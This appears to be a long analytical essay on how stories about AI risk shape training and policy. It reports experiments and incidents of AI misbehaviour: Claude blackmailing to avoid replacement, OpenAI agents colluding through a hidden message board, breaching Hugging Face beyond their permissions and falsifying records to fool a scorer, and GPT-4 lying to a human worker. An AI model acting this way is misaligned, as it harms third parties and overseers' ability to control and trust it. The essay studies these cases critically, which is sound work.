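In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which meant discarding about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles and textbooks as well as science fiction and plot summaries.

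The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, which they based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI has to design its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values instead of its developers' goals. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of questions below but not the second, so the second set is the fairer test.

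| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents had not covered. Bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising misaligned choices by six percentage points on the first set of questions and not at all on the second. The model may already have been trained on so many examples of treacherous machines that more of them made little difference.

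The model with most AI text removed is better evidence of how what people have actually written about AI affects models. It made substantially fewer misaligned choices on both sets, which suggests that existing writing about AI does make models somewhat worse. But the filter removed friendly and boring descriptions of AI as well as frightening ones, so we can't conclude from this result that portrayals of AI villains were the cause, or separate the effect of novels from that of safety research.

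Next, Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from good examples. Oddly, the model with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that developers may find it easier to train bad behaviour away once a model has a clear representation of it. They also found that some of the harm survived post-training if they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

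These were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer might still behave badly on real tasks. Each version of the model was also trained only once, because pretraining is expensive.

### What happened with larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported results from trying the same documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on roughly 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning, mathematics and programming but left out safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

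The three versions ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. More realistic conversations and tasks showed no consistent difference between the good and bad examples. In a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, the version with good examples did best, but the version with bad examples also did better than the one with neither. Bad examples worked better than good ones on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI says it has no good explanation, but thinks that any discussion of the subject may make a model more alert to it.

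*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well a motive learned from documents survives later training, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose a crew for a trading ship. In one experiment, a model was first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when that costs more. It was then trained on examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the examples to favour profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked.

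This trading game has no villains, but if its result holds more widely, a little ordinary training could overwrite what a model has learned from sinister stories. A few badly chosen examples could just as easily undo the influence of wholesome ones. Baines and colleagues caution that they tested published methods, and that AI companies may use better ones.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail people?

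In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company. According to Fortune (2025), the model had access to emails showing that another AI was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic then tested other companies' models, and Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that they behaved similarly.

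A year later Anthropic offered an explanation that made headlines. Leistner (2026) covered it in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. The researchers considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or whether it had spread from another part of the training. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary conversations, while the blackmail test had the model act by itself with tools such as email. In this unfamiliar setting, the model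 fell back on expectations about AI that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. That role for science fiction is a plausible guess.

Some evidence supports that guess. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model expected different behavior from Claude than from AI in general, but not that its expectations of AI in general came from fiction. To test that directly, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without science fiction. Tice and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small scale, leaving out all discussion of AI.

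Kutasov and colleagues did show that new text could help. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked better still, and a fairly small set of them cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to almost zero.

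Anthropic found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training, while OpenAI found almost no benefits outside the multiple-choice questions. The difference may be due to the documents, since Anthropic's described the character of its own assistant in detail and OpenAI's were stories about various AIs. Anthropic also included safety training, which could have strengthened the documents' effect. Nobody outside the two companies has repeated either experiment on their models, so it is too early to say which result is typical.

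### Should anyone stop writing about rogue AI?

Developers could remove stories about treacherous machines from the training data, but in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Filtering makes more sense for text that a misbehaving system could use, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

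Adding good examples has more support, and people have started to produce them in bulk. Aaron Silverbook received $5,000 to generate about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well, and his group, Hyperstition, supplied stories for some of the experiments by Tice and colleagues. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, adding good examples reduced average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, a fairly small loss if the improvement in behaviour is real.

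Many of the positive documents, including the best ones, describe an AI that considers deceiving people or seizing power and then decides against it. Leaving out the temptation would remove much of the lesson, so a good story for a model may resemble a good story for a person.

Asking writers to hold back is the weakest remedy. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" of training text. It argues that if such stories prove harmful, companies should leave them out of the data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing the subject. It compares a superintelligence whose conduct depends on such details to a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything people have written, while its passengers beg everyone not to mention Death Valley. The group writes frightening scenarios itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

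AI Futures Project also claimed that pretraining has only a minor influence on how aligned a model is. The later experiment by Tice and colleagues casts some doubt on that, because good examples from pretraining still made a large difference after post-training. The results are closer to the group's view on the narrower question of whether more stories about villains make a finished model worse. The group also expects post-training to matter more as companies train models to succeed at difficult tasks. If models learn to seek power because it helps them succeed, even a large number of positive stories may not prevent it.

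Silence would also deprive human readers of useful warnings. Engineers can't test for a failure that nobody has described, and the scenario about an AI designing its successor shows how a published warning can become a safety test. Officials and voters need to know about the danger too. One writer's silence would have almost no effect on a model, and even if every writer stopped tomorrow, HAL would still be in the old books and reviews. Developers choose what goes into their training data, so it makes more sense to ask them, rather than writers, to address the problem.

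### Whether stories of human misuse carry the same risk

In a typical misuse story the AI does as it is told, so a model that imitated it would obey criminals too readily rather than rebel. None of these experiments tested whether such stories have that effect. Tice and colleagues report that their well-behaved model became slightly more misaligned after post-training. They attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which concerned deception and power-seeking, and the standard safety data they used afterwards, which was mostly about refusing harmful requests. A model may therefore need separate training against resisting control and against helping criminals.

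Text about misuse can also supply knowledge. A thriller that mentions a deadly virus gives a model little information that would help a murderer, but a detailed technical paper might give it more. Filtering is more promising here, and Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which careful filtering left models with very little knowledge of particular technical subjects.

People can get ideas from misuse warnings too. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his associates had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. The group never produced a working weapon, but the warnings had reached people who wanted one.

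Fear of what other people will do with AI can also feed a race to build it. Altman's email to Musk was about building it before Google did, and in 2017 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to both men that they shared Musk's fear that the head of DeepMind could create "an AGI dictatorship". The physicist Leo Szilard had acted on a similar fear about the atomic bomb. He read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, *The World Set Free*, in 1932, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later. Because Wells had shown him where it might lead, he arranged for the British Admiralty to keep his patent secret. In 1939, afraid that Germany would build the bomb first, he helped persuade the American government to start work on one.

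## Whether the story blames the machine or the people

The atomic bombs in Wells's novel do nothing until somebody drops them, so readers know whom to blame. AI agents can work for days without further orders, which gives a writer more choice about whom to blame. A writer describing the same week in July 2026 could blame the agents by writing "OpenAI's agents went rogue" or blame the company by writing "OpenAI ran a dangerous test without its usual safeguards."

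Such choices affect blame. In 2010 the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people reports of accidents that differed mainly in grammar. For example, one version said a woman had ignited a napkin, and another said the napkin had ignited. Readers blamed the woman more, and wanted her to pay more, when the report said she had ignited it. Ziv Epstein and colleagues later asked people to judge who deserved credit for an AI-generated picture. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how they divided responsibility among the people involved. Neither experiment was about a cyberattack, so the size of the effect on a story like the Hugging Face breach is unknown.

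Press coverage focused mostly on the machines. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collects early examples, including The Hill's report that agents "went rogue" and an Associated Press joke that the director of *The Terminator* "did warn us". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) used the same phrase, but its title also named OpenAI as the one assigning blame.

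### The case against "going rogue"

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks nobody should call AI "rogue". "Machines don't have intent," he writes. "They have instructions." Nobody says a Tesla went rogue when its software misses a stop sign. In his view, talk of rogue AI shifts liability from the programmer to the program and leads policymakers to believe that AI is uncontrollable. He thinks they should instead set safety standards for the people who write it.

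Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the rogue framing helps OpenAI by absolving the company and making its models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". Lawfare also found it revealing that OpenAI's first disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured test. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Fortune (2026) that phrases such as "going rogue" make AI harder to control.

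Others apply the argument to AI in general. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that when people treat a machine as an agent, the power they think they are giving it goes instead to whoever designs and controls it. Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that people find it easier to fear an imaginary autonomous machine than the institutions already causing harm. Like El Louadi, he thinks this fear helps the largest companies.

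### Disobedience without malice

Lewis defines intent as a machine deciding to act in its own interests, and he says this has never happened. But the takeover story that researchers tell doesn't require such intent. A system can do something its makers forbade because it helps finish the job they set. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, computer scientist Justin Cappos explains the July breach this way, saying that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless somebody has trained them not to. He also blames competition, which gives companies little reason to impose safety controls that their rivals don't.

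The comparison with a Tesla is therefore incomplete. Engineers need different precautions against an agent that breaks into another company to improve its test score, because it has done something difficult that nobody asked it to do, whereas a car that drives past a stop sign has failed at its task.

Such behaviour is hard to describe without words like "wanted" and "planned". When his account of the breach drew complaints, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when the behaviour makes little sense without it. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) argues in response that words such as "conspiring" make it easy to forget that the company failed, and that Patel's word "civilization" prompts readers to imagine a society before anyone has established that one exists.

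Patel has a respectable precedent in the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as wanting to win, whatever is going on inside it. That justifies saying "the agents were trying to fool the scorer", which helps predict what they would do next, but not "civilization", which helps predict very little.

Admitting that a machine acted doesn't excuse anyone either. If a zoo leaves a gate open and a tiger mauls a visitor, the zoo is responsible even though the tiger did the mauling. The zoo can't defend itself by saying that tigers are dangerous, since that is why it should have closed the gate. The lawyer Douglas Wood takes a similar view of AI in *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?*, where responsibility starts with the people who design, deploy and supervise a system.

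### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences about OpenAI's test of GPT-4 on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The model couldn't solve it, so in his telling it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker believed it. One of the presenters called this terrifying.

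Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares Harari's version with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. When the model lost track of the job, they reminded it that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. Harari's version closely follows OpenAI's published description of the test, which left out the prompts and the human help.

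People therefore supplied the goal, the method and the false identity, but the model came up with the excuse. According to OpenAI's description of the test, GPT-4, when asked to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make something up. Quanta explains that poor eyesight is a statistically likely reason for someone to need help with a CAPTCHA. That may well be how the model arrived at the lie, but the worker still believed it. A company thinking of letting a model deal with its customers would want to know that it might lie to them without being told to.

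A fair summary is that researchers told a model to hire someone under a false name, and it invented a lie to complete the task. This is much less alarming than a machine that devises the whole scheme, but more worrying than Quanta suggested when it concluded that we need not fear AI systems tricking us to avoid shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to". The magazine later corrected its account of how people had guided the model.

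The essay also quotes Melanie Mitchell on the theory behind such stories, that a system with almost any goal will seek resources and try to keep running. She replies that people don't behave like this, and that someone asked to fetch a coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world. She says the models' fluent language creates the illusion of a survival instinct. But she also warns that AI systems with access to a bank account could have "catastrophic effects" even if they were only playing a role. She thereby concedes most of what a safety engineer needs, because a machine can lose a bank's money without having any desires.

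### The Hugging Face breach, told twice

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account of the July breach. The three researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their findings support a story that blames the machines.

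OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which no person had told them to do. Their instructions allowed each agent to attack only one program, through one specific flaw. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and a few held back, but most carried on. One agent's justification was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

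OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes facts that would support a story blaming people. OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives customers. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents had no good way to give up. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not use them on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In late May, one team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system, and the staff who repaired it wiped the agents' message board without realizing its importance. Testing resumed, and the agents built another board. Axios put these warning signs in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

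Both stories are accurate, but each leaves out something the breach required. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The company's choices therefore mattered a great deal, and the models' good behaviour depended heavily on them. Even the disobedience had a human cause, since OpenAI found that training had unintentionally reinforced a growing habit of cheating.

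Some early reports were wrong in ways that favoured one story or the other. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues later read. The Nation's description of a planned cover-up also needs qualifying. The agents looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people.

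The agents had misunderstood the scorer, too. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but believed it would reject any answer they had not reached in the approved way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were reached, so the agents gained nothing by the attack. These agents were less far-sighted than the machine in the takeover story, although mistaken attackers can still do damage.

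The evidence is stronger for the machines' part than for the people's. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators put the quality of its safeguards and response outside the investigation's scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of its failures. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

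OpenAI's August account weakens Khlaaf's charge a little. In it, OpenAI refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", but also lists its own mistakes and says the incident should never have happened. A company can evidently describe its machines as disobedient and still accept blame, at least when outsiders are investigating.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers a third description in its title. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal accident" for disasters in systems so complicated and tightly connected that small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. The idea fits a breach in which a software flaw, an impossible task and a misread outage all played a part. But it can also excuse people for deliberate choices, such as the decision to run the test without the monitors.

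### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The breach prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, Claude had to break into fictional computers to find a piece of secret information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

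| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Recognised this in all four runs and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
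| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models, and it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In this case a company preferred the story that blames people, which suggests that AI companies don't always gain by blaming the machine. Blaming a faulty set-up protects the reputation of the developer's product, and a set-up is usually easier to repair than a model's character. Anthropic also used the distinction to contrast itself with OpenAI.

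Its description is fair for most of what happened, since a model that believes it is in an exercise has little reason to stop. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. In two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but in all four it continued after recognising that the system was real. A human tester who did that would have a weak case for blaming the instructions. Anthropic said that the most recent model behaved best, but warned against reading much into three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

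### What July 2026 changed

Before July, people who dismissed takeover as speculation could say that machines misbehaved only when researchers set them up to do so. Quanta reports, for example, that Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. In the transcripts Quanta cites, researchers had ordered the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". That reply no longer fits every case, because OpenAI's instructions ruled out what its agents did. Before Hugging Face knew who was responsible, it said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* goes further and treats the urge to dismiss such events as a form of denial.

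The breach also bears on the theory that Mitchell criticised, which predicts that agents will gather resources that might be useful. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that 66 had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail, so the numbers are rough.

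There was much less evidence of the predicted urge to survive. Several agents agreed to risky experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help the others. One wrote that it would "obey collective". Unlike HAL 9000, which kills to avoid being switched off, some of these agents gave up their own chance of success to help unfamiliar agents with the same problem. This is only partly reassuring, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves may be harder to stop than a single machine that won't.

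The attack was unauthorised, but it was not a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators saw no plan to gain lasting power over people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents noted this, told the others and waited. Others went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster before the company began to stop them. People regained control with moderate effort, so the breach falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

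Krikke's claim that no AI has "permanently outgrown recoverable human oversight" therefore remains true. But it would become false only once an AI had already taken over, which is too late for a warning. The July evidence makes it much more credible that agents will exceed their permissions, cooperate without orders and override limits they recognise, as they do in the takeover story. It has little bearing on the story's later steps, in which machines defeat a determined human effort to stop them.

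### What people did with AI

The breach was a case of carelessness by OpenAI, not misuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A choice between blaming rogue machines and blaming malicious people leaves out cases like this one.

Deliberate misuse was common in the same period. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. That November it described an espionage campaign by a group it identified as sponsored by the Chinese state, which targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done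 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. These are a company's accounts of its own product, and some outside experts complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check.

Anthropic called the campaign "AI-orchestrated", which emphasises the machine over the people who planned the crime. Some news reports did something similar in January 2026 when they quoted an apology from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users of the social network X had it turn photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. A chatbot will produce an apology for anyone who asks, and the users and the company were the ones who should have apologised.

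Misuse has so far hurt many more people than runaway agents have, but the two problems can share a cause. The spies had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude also attacked real organisations under a false belief about what it was doing, though that belief came from a mistake. A model that checked more carefully whether it had permission would be safer in both cases.

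### When a person orders the takeover

In some scenarios the machine seizes power because somebody told it to. In a crude attempt at this in April 2023, an anonymous user gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but nothing came of it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a more serious version in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems did that work, a head of state or the head of an AI company might need hardly anyone's help. The report's most troubling possibility is a secret loyalty, in which a developer trains a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody.

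The victims of a coup carried out by an AI system secretly loyal to the coup's leader would experience it as an AI takeover, while the leader would regard the system as perfectly obedient. The moral blame clearly belongs to the leader. But a campaign directed only at bad leaders would miss part of the remedy, because inspectors would need technical methods for finding a hidden loyalty. Much the same methods could reveal a system that was hiding goals of its own. "Keep AI under human control" is also a poor slogan against a coup, because it doesn't specify who should have that control.

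The July breach suggests how rogue machines and human misuse could combine. OpenAI describes an agent that had paused because it had classed an action as unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" on the message board, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a person was giving such orders, but an intruder who found the board might have been able to give them, and so direct a large group of agents skilled at hacking at someone else's expense.

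### Harm from many small decisions

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. The "decisive" kind is a sudden catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligence. The "accumulative" kind builds up through many smaller harms that make one another worse. In her main example, AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption wear down trust and institutions until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

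Her argument undermines the usual division between existential risk and present harms. If she is right, someone working on misinformation or insecure software may also be reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe. Her scenario also differs from passive loss of control, because people might still be making the decisions while their society falls apart.

The accumulative account is weak because almost any harm could count as a contribution. Societies also recover from damage, and sometimes a scandal leads to better rules. To show that the risk is existential, someone would have to explain why the harms reinforce one another faster than people can repair them. Researchers could look for early evidence. For example, they could check whether people in places with more AI-generated fraud also lose trust in their courts and elections, and whether that trust returns.

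This kind of danger is hard to turn into a story because it has no obvious villain. A bank closes branches because its chatbot is cheaper, a newspaper replaces reporters with software, and a ministry lets an algorithm decide whom to investigate. Each manager may have good reasons and break no law. An audience looking for a rogue machine or a wicked user would find neither and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

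## What each framing asks of law and policy

Legislators have to specify who must do what, so they need to define the danger more precisely than a film-maker does. The table lists possible remedies for each danger. A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Danger | Remedies it suggests | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Limits on training, safety cases, treaties | A few developers and rival governments |
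| Misuse | Access controls, customer checks, criminal law | Developers, suppliers such as DNA manufacturers, and users |
| Present harms | Anti-discrimination law, privacy law, product liability | Every employer, bank or public agency that uses AI, and the firms that supply them |

Policies to prevent an AI takeover apply to few companies but may fail if a rival country refuses to adopt them. A single country can deal with many of AI's present harms by itself, though its regulators must then supervise thousands of organisations.

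Four measures serve more than one purpose:

| Shared measure | Against takeover | Against misuse | Against present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Does the model resist shutdown? | Will it help to make a weapon? | Does it treat some groups worse? |
| Incident reporting | Agents exceed their permissions | Criminals exploit a model | Software wrongly refuses benefits |
| Independent audits | Do the company's monitors work? | Do its safeguards work? | Are its decisions fair? |
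| Model security | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Makes theft harder | Little effect |

A shared measure addresses a particular danger only if someone designs it to. For example, a test for knowledge of weapons won't detect whether a hiring tool marks down women.

### Where the remedies conflict

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot check who uses it, withdraw it or switch it off, and users can remove its safeguards. People who fear misuse or takeover therefore have good reason to oppose the release of a very capable open-weight model. But outside researchers can examine such models for bias, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Open-weight models also make it harder for a few firms to control the technology.

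The American government has both supported open-source AI and warned about its misuse. AGORA's summary of the Trump administration's strategy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, lists support for open-source AI alongside biosecurity measures. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, warned that people can use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes once developers have released them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

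Concentrating AI development in a few laboratories creates a similar conflict, because it makes inspection easier but also helps anyone planning an AI-enabled coup. Legislators could reduce the conflict by dividing authority, for example by having inspectors report to parliament as well as to the government.

Measures against misuse can also conflict with privacy. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a complaint by Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, at a Washington panel in December 2026. He said some laws require websites to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information they would need to do it. Checking the customers of a powerful AI model would raise the same difficulty.

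### Language and policy

The way a problem is described can affect which remedy people choose. In *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk at Cambridge, Stone (2024) recounts an experiment in which about 500 people read the same crime statistics with different metaphors. Those who read about crime as a beast tended to want more police and prisons, while those who read about it as a virus were more likely to want social reform. Other researchers later ran similar experiments and found that the metaphor had no effect, so the result is less secure than its popularity suggests.

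Stone also analysed 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Companies consistently described AI as a race. Campaigners often used the language of war but didn't name a credible enemy. Stone thinks the public then supplied one, usually a foreign state, which made the companies' talk of winning a race sound sensible. If he is right, a vague warning about AI could increase support for building it faster. But his sample shows only how people talked, so his account of what the public concluded is an interpretation.

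A policy that follows a frightening story may have had other causes. The evidence that the story influenced the policy is stronger if the policy was not already under way, if there is a record of someone acting because of the story, or if the policy's text contains traces of it.

### Von der Leyen and the extinction statement

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement from that May in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, cite the speech as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions".

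The speech shows that the extinction statement had reached the top of the European Union, but it is poor evidence that the statement changed the law. The AI Act was already before Parliament, where two committees had voted on 11 May 2023 to add duties for the makers of large general models, nearly three weeks before the statement appeared. Alongside her warning about extinction, von der Leyen offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers to train AI models, but she also called for an international panel of experts like the one on climate change.

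The summit at Bletchley Park that November had a clearer influence on the AI Act. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that warned of risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words, evidently copied from the declaration, appear in recital 110 of the Act, which legislators completed the following year. A recital is not binding, but it guides courts and officials in interpreting the law.

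It is less certain that a takeover story led to the summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late May and announced the summit about a week after the extinction statement. The timing is consistent with such a story having influenced him, but he also wanted Britain to lead in a fashionable industry. Whatever his motive, the phrase that entered European law covers both misuse and loss of control.

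Bareis and colleagues also point out that in 2024 the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, who often warns about existential risk, to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. He may have influenced the details, but the AI Act already mentioned problems of control by then. They also claim that Marc Andreessen and J.D. Vance helped make existential risk central to American policy. This is hard to accept because Andreessen treats regulation as the threat, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

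### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which causes a submarine to sink in the opening scenes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, later told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty to worry about. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI.

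Reed's remark is first-hand evidence that the film made an impression, but he said it added to existing concerns. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. Biden had also seen how AI could fake pictures and clone voices. White House (2024) traces the order to voluntary commitments that Biden and Vice President Harris had obtained from 15 companies. Fred Kaplan described a decision that followed from *WarGames*, but nobody has described one that followed from this film.

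The order also covered much more than rogue machines. It required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests, and it promoted checks on purchases of synthetic DNA. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs among its subjects. The order shows little sign that the film distracted Biden from present harms. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

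### Britain changes "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that the British government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. The committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract ministers from more immediate problems. It thought large language models would mainly make existing crimes easier. It also wanted the government to give more attention to competition and copyright.

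On 14 February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair said the institute had focused on security from the start.

The new name looks like a success for the misuse framing, but it probably reflected a political change that had already happened, not the Lords' influence. The announcement came three days after the Paris summit, where Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the final declaration. A British government that wanted good relations with Trump had an obvious reason to drop a word his administration disliked.

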